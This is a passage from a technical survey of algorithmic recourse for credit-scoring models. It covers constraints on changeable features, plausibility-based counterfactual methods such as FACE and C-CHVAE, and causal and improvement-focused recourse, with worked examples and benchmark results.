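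The method needs only the model and the rules, not personal data. Lawless and colleagues used it on Pennsylvania's risk assessment tool for criminal sentencing, which scores offenders on 37 features and rates those with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. They allowed every feature, including criminal history, to change except age and gender. Even so, they found two groups, defined by age and gender, whose members could never be rated low-risk.

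When features are continuous, nobody can list every file an applicant could reach. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) draw permitted changes at random and estimate what share of them win approval. If 299 draws all fail, a lender can conclude, with a 5% risk of error, that fewer than 1% of permitted changes would work, but not that none would. Suppose the loan applicant can close up to two loans and raise her income by at most £6,700, but will be approved only if she closes both and earns at least £6,667 more. About 0.17% of her permitted changes meet both conditions, so 299 random draws would miss them all 61% of the time.

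### Who writes the rules

All these methods depend on someone's list of permitted changes, and researchers disagree about what belongs on it. For the German Credit data, Ustun and colleagues let applicants change the loan amount by asking for less, shorten the loan, and change their record of missed payments. Kothari and colleagues, who include Ustun, allow none of these three features to change.

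Kothari and colleagues recommend auditing a model with indisputable rules about how an applicant's features can change. An applicant with no route to approval under these rules has none under stricter ones either. The audit can therefore prove that some applicants have no route to approval, but not that the others have one, because they may face personal obstacles that the rules leave out.

This reasoning applies to whether any route exists, but not to the share of changes that work. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) rates each feature by how often permitted changes to it lead to approval. It describes the score under indisputable rules as an upper bound on the true one, but the true score can be higher. If two of ten permitted changes work, the score is 20%. If a personal obstacle rules out six of the eight that fail, the score rises to 50%.

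When experts disagree about the rules, Cheon and colleagues suggest checking for recourse under each version. If an applicant has no recourse under any of them, the disagreement doesn't affect the result. They also remove one rule at a time to find out which one prevents recourse.

Budde and colleagues propose asking people, before the search begins, to mark the features they cannot change and rank the others by difficulty. They tested this on simulated loan applicants, choosing at random which of four features (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration) each applicant could change. They then ran an exhaustive search that accepted only plausible applicant profiles.

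| Features the applicant can change | Applicants for whom the search found an approved file |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

A faster neural-network method still found a way to get approval for 83.6% of applicants who could change only one feature, but only about a quarter of its suggestions were plausible.

Rankings alone had a milder effect because they don't forbid anything. The share of applicants with an approved file stayed at 95.9%, but 39% to 49% of the suggestions included the feature the applicant had ranked hardest. If she ranked it hardest because she couldn't change it at all, the advice would be useless, yet an audit would count it as a success. These preferences were simulated, so the experiment does not show which features real borrowers can change.

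Markou and colleagues combine rules from experts with rules inferred from data. One expert rule is that anyone who gains education must also get older. An algorithm infers the other rules by looking for causal links between features. The method applies both kinds of rule as penalties when training the model that generates counterfactuals. These penalties discourage violations but, unlike constraints in an integer programme, don't rule them out.

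Even a strictly enforced list of restrictions blocks only the changes that someone thought to forbid. In an experiment with young adults, Ustun and colleagues fixed age and number of dependents and left everything else changeable, including the counts of late payments. Their model gave a positive weight of 0.85 to payments made 60 to 89 days late. One of the changes suggested to a 28-year-old who had never paid that late was to do so once. The new value was a whole number within the permitted range, and the applicant could easily have made the change.

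Rules about which features may change can also be too strict. In the rules that Kothari and colleagues published for the Give Me Some Credit dataset, one entry allows the number of real-estate loans only to increase, while another allows it only to decrease. This may be an error in the appendix, but if the software enforced both entries, nobody could change that feature, and some people may have been unable to change their predictions because of the rules instead of the model.

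Checking a list of rules by hand gets harder as features are added. For the FICO data, Kothari and colleagues wrote 20 rules that connect features, but their 43 features form 903 pairs. Most pairs need no rule, though someone has to decide which ones do. Even a file that satisfies all 20 rules may not resemble any real borrower.

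## Keeping counterfactuals close to real data

*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) compares the advice that three methods gave a 36-year-old applicant whom a lender's model predicted would default. The applicant, from the Give Me Some Credit data, had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times.

| Feature | Applicant | Random search nearby | Ustun and colleagues' method | Search among realistic files |
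|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments over 90 days late | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Real-estate loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |

The random search returned fractions and a negative number of loans. The method of Ustun and colleagues returned only possible values, but its recommendation was for the applicant to make one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more payments 60 to 89 days late. The last method, which searches among files that resemble real ones, removed all seven late payments.

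This model, like the one Ustun and colleagues trained, evidently counts payments 60 to 89 days late in an applicant's favour. The realistic file is more sensible advice, but it doesn't show that quirk to anyone who wants to contest the refusal.

Pawelczyk and colleagues define a data-supported counterfactual as the nearest file that the model approves and that has a nonzero probability in the real population. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so every method has to estimate which files are realistic.

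### Paths through real cases

Poyiadzi and colleagues give two examples of bad advice. A severely disabled person who was refused life insurance might be told to do more sport. A low-skilled mortgage applicant might be told to double his salary, which he may be unable to do without first gaining skills. Their method, FACE, therefore searches for an approved case in a region with many data points, and for a path to it that also passes through such regions.

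1. Treat every case in the data as a point, and connect two points if they are close together and the rules allow a move between them.
2. Give each connection a weight, which is its length multiplied by a number that is larger where data are sparse. In their synthetic experiments this number is −log *p*, where *p* is the estimated density halfway along the connection.
3. List the cases that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie where the density is high enough.
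4. Find the path with the lowest total weight from the applicant to any case on the list, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest routes.

Suppose the mortgage applicant could reach an approved case in one step of length 1, with a density of 0.01 at its midpoint. That step has a weight of 4.6. A detour through someone with a vocational qualification takes two steps of length 0.8, each with a density of 0.2 at its midpoint. Their total weight is 2.6, so FACE takes the detour, although it is 60% longer.

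The result is a real case, so its values are possible and somebody has had that combination of them. An applicant can also add personal rules. If she is unwilling to divorce, for example, the lender deletes every connection that requires it. Poyiadzi and colleagues call such knowledge essential, because a dense path may otherwise lead to a younger applicant or one of another sex. (Their printed pseudocode gets the rule wrong. Followed literally, it connects two distant cases whenever the move between them is forbidden.)

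They tested FACE on synthetic data and on handwritten digits, where it turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of real images with gradually changing shapes. They did not test it on loans, where each point on the path is a different person, usually recorded only once. A chain of borrowers with gradually rising salaries shows that people exist at every salary level, but not that anyone has moved from one level to the next, a weakness that the digit tests don't reveal.

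### Searching through a generative model

FACE can return only files that are already in the data, whereas a generative model can produce new ones. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) presents C-CHVAE, a method that uses a pair of neural networks called an autoencoder. The encoder compresses a file into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the file from the code. Because the decoder has learned from real files, a code close to a real one should produce a realistic file.

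1. Encode the applicant's file, taking her immutable features into account.
2. Draw random codes close to hers and decode each into a file, leaving the immutable features unchanged.
3. Run the lender's model on these files. If it refuses them all, draw codes from further away.
4. When it approves some, return the file whose code is closest to hers. If the search leaves the range of codes seen in training, stop without a result.

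The decoder uses a suitable distribution for each feature, such as one that produces only whole numbers from zero upwards for counts. The method measures distance between the autoencoder's codes, so nobody has to decide how far apart two occupations are. However, the autoencoder learns those distances by compressing data, so they may not reflect how hard a change is for the applicant.

In a synthetic example, the data form three clusters, and the model approves any point whose second feature is above 6. For points in the lower right cluster, the nearest approved point is straight up, in a corner with no data. Two methods that look for the nearest counterfactual both returned points there, while C-CHVAE mostly returned points inside the clusters.

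*CARLA*, a benchmark of 11 methods by Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, also describes REVISE, which follows a gradient through the codes instead of sampling them at random. REVISE cannot keep immutable features fixed.

For photographs, researchers have also used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The search adds noise to a photograph and then removes it in many small steps, nudging each step towards the desired class. More noise permits larger changes but preserves less of the original. The nudges usually follow the classifier's gradient, as adversarial attacks do, so the diffusion model has to filter out changes that would not occur in a real image.

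*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) argues that both FACE and searches through an autoencoder's codes can return outliers because neither follows the gradient of the data's density. FACE's density threshold gives some protection against outliers, but keeping a code close to a real one doesn't guarantee any.

### Choosing files by their likelihood

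Two methods from 2026 calculate how probable each file is among people with the favourable outcome. Both use a probabilistic circuit, which computes this probability by multiplying simple distributions for single features within groups of similar people, then taking a weighted average over the groups.

Suppose 60% of good borrowers belong to a group in which 80% own their home and 70% have a high income. Among the other 40%, 10% own their home and 20% have a high income. The circuit gives the combination of owning a home and having a high income a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.344. Treating the two features as independent across all good borrowers would give only 0.26, so the circuit has captured part of the correlation between them.

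Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, look for the most probable file that the model accepts and that satisfies the rules for the applicant. Solving this separately for each person is slow, so they train a neural network to propose an answer. The network takes as input the applicant's immutable features, the probability of her current file, and a summary of how distant and how typical the nearest accepted cases are. For every other feature, it outputs a probability for each permitted value. A local search then undoes unnecessary changes or repairs a proposal that the model rejects.

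The second method, by Sabu and colleagues, replaces the single best file with a distribution from which the lender can draw many. It starts from *p*⁺(*x*), the probability of file *x* among people with the favourable outcome, and makes files further from the applicant's file *x*⁻ less likely:

*p*⁺(*x*) exp(−δ‖*x* − *x*⁻‖₁ − ν‖*x* − *x*⁻‖₀), rescaled to add up to 1.

Here δ penalises the total size of the changes and ν penalises the number of features changed. Suppose one profile has a probability of 0.09 and a distance of 4, while another has a probability of 0.01 and a distance of 1. Setting δ = 1 and ν = 0 changes the closer profile from a ninth as likely as the other to 2.2 times as likely.

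The circuit can make this adjustment exactly, without retraining, and can also hold immutable features constant. The method then draws up to 10,000 files, discards those that the model rejects or that break causal rules, groups the rest and returns the most central file in each group.

Some draws must be discarded because resembling successful applicants does not guarantee approval. On Adult and German Credit, only about 18% of the draws passed both checks. When Sabu and colleagues trained PAR's network without the term that rewards approval, the lender's model approved 87% of the network's proposals on Adult, 18% on Give Me Some Credit and 5% on German Credit.

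### Measuring resemblance to real data

Researchers use several measures of plausibility, and a file can do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest real case | Finds the closest training case with the desired outcome | Impossible values close to real ones |
| Agreement of neighbours | Finds the share of the nearest real cases that the model puts in the same class | How far away those cases are |
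| Outlier score | Compares the distance to the nearest case with the distances between real cases | Files close to a real case that is itself an outlier |
| Likelihood | Calculates the file's probability or density under a model of the data | Errors in that model |

Plain distance can make an impossible counterfactual look realistic. The one with minus 1.4 late payments would be only about 0.8 standard deviations from an ordinary applicant with the same income and age, one open loan and no late payments. An outlier score that divides the distance to the nearest borrower by that borrower's distance to its own nearest neighbour can also mislead. If these distances are 2 and 4, the ratio is only 0.5, which suggests the counterfactual is realistic even though both it and the borrower are unusual.

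Likelihood accounts for how features combine, but its values are hard to compare between models. Papers usually report the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more plausible files. Recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds adds 6.9 to this number for every file, and dividing incomes into bands also changes it.

Furman and colleagues therefore score all the methods in their benchmark with the same kind of density model. They fit it to cases grouped by the classifier's predictions, so a counterfactual scores well if it resembles applicants the classifier approves, whether or not they repaid. Sabu and colleagues instead base their tractable recourse distributions on people whose actual outcome was favourable.

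### What plausibility costs

The nearest data-supported counterfactual is at least as far from the original input as the nearest counterfactual of any kind. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2020) also claim that it is at most twice as far if the generative model is perfect. In their proof, they take the nearest counterfactual of any kind, find the realistic file closest to it and assume that the lender's model approves that file, which it may not.

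Lender B from the earlier example is a counterexample if income and payments into the account are perfectly correlated, so every real applicant has the same standardised value for both. The nearest counterfactual is 0.63 away from the applicant, but the realistic file closest to that counterfactual still scores −0.8, so lender B rejects it. The nearest realistic file that lender B approves is 1.41 away from the applicant, 2.2 times as far as the nearest counterfactual, and this ratio can grow without limit as the weights become more extreme.

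Like Ustun and colleagues, Pawelczyk and colleagues measure the difficulty of a change in percentiles. They imagine a 22-year-old without a degree who could get credit by cutting her card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 and raising her savings from 200 to 600. These changes total 40 percentiles and produce a file that resembles real ones. Raising her monthly income from 2,500 to 10,000 and closing three of her five loans would total 75 percentiles and make her file an outlier.

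In this example the realistic advice is also easier to follow, but the two goals conflicted in experiments on two credit datasets. C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were closer to real cases than those of three other methods, but they tended to require a larger maximum percentile shift.

The CARLA benchmark shows how many features such methods change. The table gives results for a neural network. "Redundant changes" is the average number of features that could return to their original values, one at a time, without losing the desired output.

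| Data | Method | Neighbours in the desired class | Redundant changes | Fixed features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Wachter and colleagues | 23% | 4.45 | 0.83 |
| Adult | DiCE | 71% | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Adult | FACE | 60% | 5.11 | 1.41 |
| Adult | REVISE | 20% | 8.65 | 1.33 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Wachter and colleagues | 58% | 6.56 | 0.71 |
| Give Me Some Credit | DiCE | 90% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
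| Give Me Some Credit | FACE | 98% | 9.00 | 0.98 |
| Give Me Some Credit | REVISE | 100% | 9.50 | 0.97 |

On Give Me Some Credit, FACE and REVISE have almost perfect neighbour scores, but 93% of the people in the dataset had no serious payment problems, so high scores are easy to get. On Adult, where only 24% of people have the desired outcome, REVISE did slightly worse than the plain search.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that methods like REVISE change so many features because the decoder does not rebuild files exactly. The 36-year-old's income, for example, rose by 53.82 for no obvious reason. The redundancy test restores one feature at a time, so its figures do not mean that an applicant could skip nine changes at once. A file well past the decision boundary may keep its new outcome if any one change is undone, but not if several are.

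Age was the only feature supposed to stay fixed in the Give Me Some Credit tests, but FACE and REVISE both changed it in nearly every case. FACE as originally described can prevent this, but the benchmark's version can fix only binary features.

The experiments on tractable recourse distributions isolate the effect of likelihood more cleanly, because Sabu and colleagues ran one of the baselines, LiCE, with and without it. LiCE, by Němeček, Pevný and Mareček, adds a likelihood to an integer programme with constraints like Russell's. In the table, "served" means that an applicant received at least one valid counterfactual that obeyed all the rules, and "distinct routes" is the average number of different sets of features that the returned counterfactuals change.

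| Data | Method | Served | Mean negative log-likelihood | Distinct routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | DiCE | 59.8% | 26.29 | 5.80 |
| Adult | LiCE without likelihood | 97.0% | 19.41 | 2.45 |
| Adult | LiCE | 89.1% | 12.11 | 1.00 |
| Adult | Tractable recourse distributions | 100% | 14.24 | 2.52 |
| German Credit | DiCE | 0.6% | 36.91 | 5.00 |
| German Credit | LiCE without likelihood | 99.1% | 32.97 | 7.72 |
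| German Credit | LiCE | 99.1% | 22.35 | 1.18 |
| German Credit | Tractable recourse distributions | 100% | 19.49 | 3.36 |
| Give Me Some Credit | DiCE | 100% | 12.83 | 4.75 |
| Give Me Some Credit | LiCE without likelihood | 100% | 18.79 | 8.62 |
| Give Me Some Credit | LiCE | 100% | 10.86 | 1.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Tractable recourse distributions | 100% | 9.74 | 1.83 |

On Adult, adding the likelihood to LiCE lowered the score by 7.3, which makes a typical suggestion about 1,500 times as probable, but it gave applicants less choice. LiCE returned ten counterfactuals per applicant, but on Adult and Give Me Some Credit all ten changed the same features, so an applicant who could not change those features had no alternative. The newer method offered an average of two or three different sets of features to change, with better likelihoods than LiCE on two of the three datasets. The comparison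 favored the newer method because it drew its counterfactuals from the same circuit that scored them.

PAR made larger changes to achieve plausibility. On German Credit, its final proposals changed 3.59 features on average, compared with 1.22 for LiCE, and their weighted L1 distance was 6.00, compared with 0.47. Without the local search, PAR's proposals changed 6.92 features. PAR's negative log-likelihood was 18.91 and LiCE's was 29.54, but these figures don't show which method gives more realistic advice, because Sabu and colleagues calculated PAR's from features divided into bands and LiCE's from the original values.

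Baseline results also vary widely between papers. On Give Me Some Credit, LiCE produced valid counterfactuals 6% of the time in the PAR experiments but 100% of the time in the later experiments on tractable recourse distributions. FACE succeeded in 9% of cases in the PAR experiments and in every case in CARLA. Different approval thresholds may explain part of this variation. Furman and colleagues warn that differences in data splits, preprocessing and classifiers can be mistaken for differences between methods.

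### Adversarial results among realistic files

The "natural adversarial examples" attack by Zhao, Dua and Singh also searches a generative model for a realistic input that changes the classifier's output. Here *I* is the encoder, *G* is the decoder and *h* is the classifier's decision.

- C-CHVAE finds the smallest ‖δ‖ for which *h*(*G*(*I*(*x*) + δ)) ≠ *h*(*x*).
- The attack finds the smallest ‖*z* − *I*(*x*)‖ for which *h*(*G*(*z*)) ≠ *h*(*x*).

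Writing *z* as *I*(*x*) + δ turns the second problem into the first. Pawelczyk and colleagues, in their comparison of counterfactuals with attacks, prove that the two are equivalent when C-CHVAE protects no features and both methods use the same encoder and decoder. Protecting features does not make a result safe, because an attacker could leave the same features unchanged.

The two methods can still return different files because both sample at random. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the files differ by at most *L*(*r*₁ + *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances at which the searches stop and *L* is the most the decoder's output can change per unit change in the code. Two searches that stop at the same distance in opposite directions could therefore return quite different files. In practice the two methods made very similar changes, as the high rank correlations reported earlier show.

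Staying close to real data excludes some adversarial results, such as a file with a negative number of late payments, but not a realistic file that the model wrongly approves. FACE, for instance, accepts any case that has a high enough density and that the model confidently approves, without checking whether the borrower repaid. A lender could remove from the list of targets any borrowers who defaulted, as the connection test of Laugel and colleagues in effect does. That would exclude the model's known mistakes, but it would not work for files produced by a generative model, because they have no recorded outcome.

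### Whose data the advice resembles

A lender observes repayment only for people who received a loan. If it has rarely lent to self-employed people, few of them appear among its good borrowers, even if those it refused would have repaid. A method that favours counterfactuals in dense regions of the data then treats self-employment as implausible.

Suppose 95% of a lender's good borrowers are employees and 5% are self-employed, their other features do not depend on employment type, and the current model treats both groups alike. A file that lists an applicant as an employee is then 19 times as likely as the same file listing her as self-employed. If a tractable recourse distribution penalises only the number of changes, its advice to a self-employed applicant will include taking a salaried job more than half the time unless the penalty weight ν is above 2.9. The advice would reproduce the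 lender's past lending patterns, even though changing jobs would not help her get approved.

The lender can prevent this by fixing her employment status, but the method must then learn what a good self-employed borrower looks like from very few examples. FACE also has trouble with isolated applicants. If it connects only cases within a set distance, an unusual applicant may have no neighbours and receive no advice. Connecting everyone to their nearest neighbours, however distant, gives her a path, but its first step may be a large change. In the PAR experiments on Adult, FACE found valid counterfactuals for 79% of people with the set distance and 100% with nearest neighbours.

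A counterfactual can describe a common profile and still be out of reach for a particular person. Suppose an insurer advises a severely disabled applicant to play sport frequently. If the insurer records disability, a density method can reject this advice because the combination is unusual. If disability is not recorded, the resulting profile looks common and passes every measure of plausibility. Similarly, borrowers with no late payments are common, but the 36-year-old with seven late payments cannot join them, because paying on time from now on will not remove the earlier late payments from the record.

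## From changed features to actions and better repayment

A counterfactual gives the values that an applicant's file would need for her loan to be approved, but she cannot edit the file directly. She has to do something, such as get a raise or pay off a debt, and one action often changes several values at once. If she works only from these target values, she may spend more effort than necessary, and sometimes she will still not get the loan.

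### How a structural causal model works

A structural causal model has one equation for each feature. The equation calculates the feature from its direct causes and a background term, which stands for everything else that affects it. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use the example of someone who saves 30% of her salary towards a home. If *S* is her annual salary and *B* is her bank balance, the equations are

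- *S* = *U*₁
- *B* = 0.3*S* + *U*₂

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the background terms. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone for whom *S* + 5*B* is at least $225,000, and her total is $200,000.

The equations work in only one direction. A higher salary raises the balance, but a gift that raises the balance does not affect the salary. To calculate the effect of a person's action, researchers replace the equation for the feature she acts on with the value she chooses, and keep the other equations. They call this replacement an intervention. The calculation for a salary of $85,000 has three steps.

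1. Work out the background terms from her current file. Her balance is $2,500 more than 30% of her salary, so *U*₂ is $2,500.
2. Replace the salary equation with *S* = 85,000.
3. Recalculate the other features. Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

A raise of $10,000 is enough, because it brings her total to exactly $225,000. A search that changes each feature separately would return a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if her salary reached $100,000, her balance would also rise to $32,500, and her total would exceed the threshold by $37,500.

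The equations leave out time. She would need about a year to save the extra $3,000, and she should know that before she applies again.

### Searching for actions instead of files

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera replace the search for the nearest counterfactual with a search for the cheapest set of interventions. For an applicant with file *x*, the method minimises

cost(*A*; *x*) subject to *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*), where *x*′ = *F*ₐ(*F*⁻¹(*x*)).

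Here *A* is the set of interventions and *h* is the lender's decision. *F*⁻¹ recovers the background terms from her file, and *F*ₐ uses them to calculate the new file, with the interventions replacing some of the equations. A developer can also limit which actions she may take and which resulting files count as plausible.

Effort includes only her own actions, so the $3,000 she saves because of her raise doesn't add to it. In the example, the nearest counterfactual has $5,000 more in the bank. When each change is divided by the feature's range, saving that amount on her current salary takes about twice as much effort as getting the raise, even though the raise changes her file more.

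Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features listed in a counterfactual generally produces that counterfactual only if none of them affects a feature outside the list. For instance, if a higher salary increases the applicant's savings, she would have to get rid of the extra money to end up with a salary of $100,000 and a balance of exactly $25,000. Side effects can also cancel the benefit of a change. A counterfactual for a model of crop yields might involve moving a rice paddy uphill, but the air is cooler there, so the predicted yield may not rise.

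The researchers tested the method on the German Credit data, using gender, age, loan amount and loan duration. They chose the causal graph themselves and fitted its equations by linear regression. For a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, the advice from the ordinary search was to wait six years. The advice from the causal search was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which according to the fitted equations would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this would take 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, the ordinary advice took 39% more effort on average when the lender used a logistic regression and 65% more when it used a decision tree.

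The causal method could not do worse than the ordinary method in this comparison, because it considers every action the ordinary method could recommend and the experiment evaluates them all using the same causal model. The percentages therefore show how much the causal method reduces costs if the equations and assumed costs are right, which the experiment did not test.

An intervention can also add to a feature instead of fixing its value. Suppose the home buyer gets a raise of $6,000 and her family lends her $2,000. If she keeps saving as before, the raise adds $1,800 to her balance, the loan adds $2,000, and her total reaches exactly $225,000. A method that set her balance to $27,000 would leave out the $1,800 and predict a refusal.

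Mahajan and colleagues instead kept the distance between files and added a penalty for values that break the causal equations. Karimi and colleagues object that acting deliberately on a feature means moving it away from the value its causes would give it. The penalty therefore discourages such actions and steers the search towards features with no causes in the model, which are often age, gender and birthplace.

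### What one pay rise does to the loan application

With her age and late payments held fixed, the refused applicant from the earlier sections needed to earn £23,333 more and close one of her two loans. Suppose she can pay off one loan for each full £20,000 of extra income. A £23,333 raise then also results in one closed loan, so the raise is the only action she needs. If her loans were held fixed too, the advice would be to get a £40,000 raise.

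A developer might sensibly hold the number of loans fixed, for example because the applicant cannot afford to pay them off on her present salary. Budde and colleagues point out that most methods restrict the altered file, and so cannot distinguish what a person does directly from what happens as a result. Someone may be unable to raise her savings by selling possessions but still save more once she earns more. A causal method can rule out direct changes to the applicant's loans and still let their number fall after a raise.

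A side effect can also lower her score. Suppose the lender's model adds 0.05 to the score for each year in the current job. The applicant has been in her job for six years, and her score is still −1. If she gets the extra money by changing employers, she loses the 0.3 that those six years added.

| What she does | Income | Open loans | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a raise and keeps both loans | £70,000 | 2 | 6 | 0 | approved |
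| Gets a raise and pays off one loan | £53,333 | 1 | 6 | 0 | approved |
| Gets a raise and keeps both loans | £53,333 | 2 | 6 | −0.42 | refused |
| Changes jobs and pays off one loan | £53,333 | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | refused |
| Changes jobs and pays off one loan | £65,333 | 1 | 0 | 0 | approved |

If a lender had promised to approve her with an income of £53,333 and one loan, it would have to break the promise or approve someone its model rejects. For the model to approve her, she would need to earn another £12,000 a year or spend just over five more years in the new job. The five-year figure allows for the little credit the model also gives for age.

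Taking a better-paid job is a single action that changes two features, raising the applicant's income and resetting her years in the job. A causal arrow from income to years in the job would misdescribe this, because a raise from her present employer would not reset her years there. Karimi and colleagues recognise such cases, and mention a better-paid job as an example, but leave them to later work. Their formula assumes that each action corresponds to one feature. A lender would have to list "get a raise" and "change jobs" as separate actions with different effects.

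### When nobody knows the causal graph

The third row of the table shows what happens if the assumed link between income and loans is wrong. Perhaps applicants with higher incomes have fewer loans only because cautious people tend to earn more and borrow less. In that case, a raise would not close a loan, and the lender would refuse her at £53,333.

Lenders can draw the causal graph from expert knowledge or infer it from data with an algorithm. Such algorithms look for pairs of features that become independent once other features are held constant. Suppose income and debt are independent among people with the same savings. Income may affect savings, which affect debt; debt may affect savings, which affect income; or savings may affect both. All three graphs imply the same pattern, so lenders can't tell which is correct from this kind of data, however much they collect. Researchers call such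 a set of graphs a Markov equivalence class.

The equations can be uncertain even when the arrows are right. Probabilistic versions of causal recourse predict a range of files an action might produce. As König and colleagues describe the rule, the average predicted score must exceed 0.5 by a chosen number of standard deviations. If that number is two, an average of 0.7 passes with a standard deviation of 0.08 but fails with 0.12. The individual version needs the full equations, but another version needs only the graph and averages over people who match the applicant on every feature the action does not affect.

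*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems together. In its example of a mortgage applicant, the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The least demanding action under each causal graph fails under the other, but a slightly more demanding plan that sets both savings and debt works under either.

The method lists every graph in the equivalence class and fits a probabilistic model to each. It then searches for actions that take little effort, checks them on fresh samples from every model and keeps the easiest one that passes. An action must pass under all the graphs in the strict version, or under a chosen share of them in the relaxed version.

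They tested both on simulated data with a known causal model and compared them with a search that picks one graph at random. Each setting had 1,000 refused cases. The table gives the number of people whose advice reversed the decision under the true model, out of the number who received any advice. The relaxed version required 80% of the graphs to agree for the first three settings and 50% for the loan data.

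| Data | One random graph | All graphs agree | Enough graphs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 6 graphs | 557 of 945 | 896 of 906 | 882 of 925 |
| 10 features, 10 graphs | 367 of 683 | 507 of 548 | 349 of 688 |
| 20 features, 20 graphs | 181 of 433 | 251 of 341 | 184 of 436 |
| Loans, 4 graphs, savings open to action | 912 of 946 | 925 of 937 | 909 of 937 |
| Loans, 8 graphs, savings not open to action | 121 of 143 | 17 of 19 | 186 of 202 |

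With three features, advice based on a guessed graph failed 41% of the time, while advice predicted to work under all six graphs failed 1% of the time. With 20 features, advice predicted to work under every graph considered still failed for 90 of 341 people. These failures probably come from fitting the equations to only 128 cases, because such advice never failed in a companion test where Li and colleagues supplied the exact equations.

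A lender's own checks can be misleading when it uses the relaxed version. With 20 features, all 436 of the version's recommendations passed a fresh check on the fitted models, but only 184 worked. A plan that passes under 16 of 20 graphs may fail under the true one. Weighting the graphs unequally can cause more recommendations to fail. When Li and colleagues deliberately gave a wrong graph 80% of the weight in a separate test on 500 cases, the number of people who received advice rose from 205 to 258, but the number it helped fell from 162 to 38.

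Requiring agreement also has a drawback, which is greatest when people have few actions open to them. In the last loan setting, only 19 of 1,000 applicants received any advice under the strict rule. Sometimes no plan works under every graph. If an applicant can change only her savings and the model uses only her debt, changing her savings won't help under a graph in which debt affects savings but not the reverse. Li and colleagues built an example with 20 graphs in which all 100 people had a plan that worked under the first 15, but nobody had one that worked under all 20.

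These tests also assumed that the true graph was on the list and that no unrecorded factor affected two features at once. A lender cannot be sure of either. The safest advice for the loan applicant is to earn £23,333 more and make sure that one loan is closed. This works whether or not the raise would have led her to close the loan anyway, although it does not protect her if she changes jobs.

### From approval to repayment

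A causal model of the features can predict whether an action will lead to approval without predicting whether the applicant will repay. The $2,000 that the home buyer borrowed from her family counted in full towards her approval, but she has to pay it back, so it may not make her better able to repay the lender.

Avasarala and colleagues make this distinction in their equations, which give each action separate effects on the features and on the real outcome. But when they look for the least burdensome action that brings a required improvement, they define improvement as a gain in the predicted score, so an action can qualify without affecting repayment.

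König and colleagues place the requirement on the outcome. Their method, improvement-focused causal recourse, adds the outcome *Y* to the causal model and looks for the cheapest action *a* for which

γ(*a*) = *P*(*Y* = 1 after the action | do(*a*), *x*)

reaches a chosen level, such as 0.95. Here *Y* = 1 means that the applicant repays, *x* is her file before she acts, and do(*a*) means that she carries out the action. Only a cause of repayment can change repayment, so the method never recommends acting on anything else.

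Even after the applicant becomes more likely to repay, she still needs the lender's model to predict that she will. König and colleagues prove that an optimal model stays accurate on average after people act on causes of the outcome, provided that no unrecorded factor affects several variables and the new records resemble those the model was trained on. This guarantee doesn't cover actions on other features. For example, if many people with Covid take cough drops, not having a cough is no longer good evidence of health.

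This result leads to a guarantee of approval. Suppose the average score after an action equals γ, and the lender approves scores above *t*. Approved applicants score at most 1 and refused applicants at most *t*. If η is the share who are approved, then γ ≤ η + (1 − η)*t*, which gives

η ≥ (γ − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

With a threshold of 0.5, an improvement probability of 0.95 guarantees approval for at least 90% of the people who follow the advice. An improvement probability of 0.75 guarantees it for at least 50%.

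The guarantee applies to a group of similar people. Advice based on the full equations uses more of the applicant's history than her new file gives an ordinary model. König and colleagues therefore propose a second model that also uses her old file and her action. In their experiments, the ordinary model also approved these applicants reliably.

They decided against requiring both improvement and approval by the current model. If improvement leads to approval, requiring approval as well changes nothing. If it does not, the lender would be withholding an easier way for the applicant to become creditworthy because its model would still reject them.

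### Testing whether advice improves the outcome

König and colleagues compared their method with ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse on four simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people on each. In three of the datasets, some features were effects or signs of the outcome, so people could easily change the prediction without changing the outcome. On those three, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse almost never improved the outcome, whereas the new method improved it reliably.

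In one of the three cases, an employer predicts programmers' skill from their education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The two older methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits (saved changes to code). The new method recommended gaining a degree or work experience.

In the fourth dataset every feature was a cause of the outcome, so gaming was impossible. Causal recourse led to improvement about half the time, because it aimed for a predicted probability of just 0.5. This suggests a simpler remedy for a lender that knows which features cause repayment but not the full equations. The lender can restrict causal recourse to those features and set a target above the minimum needed for approval.

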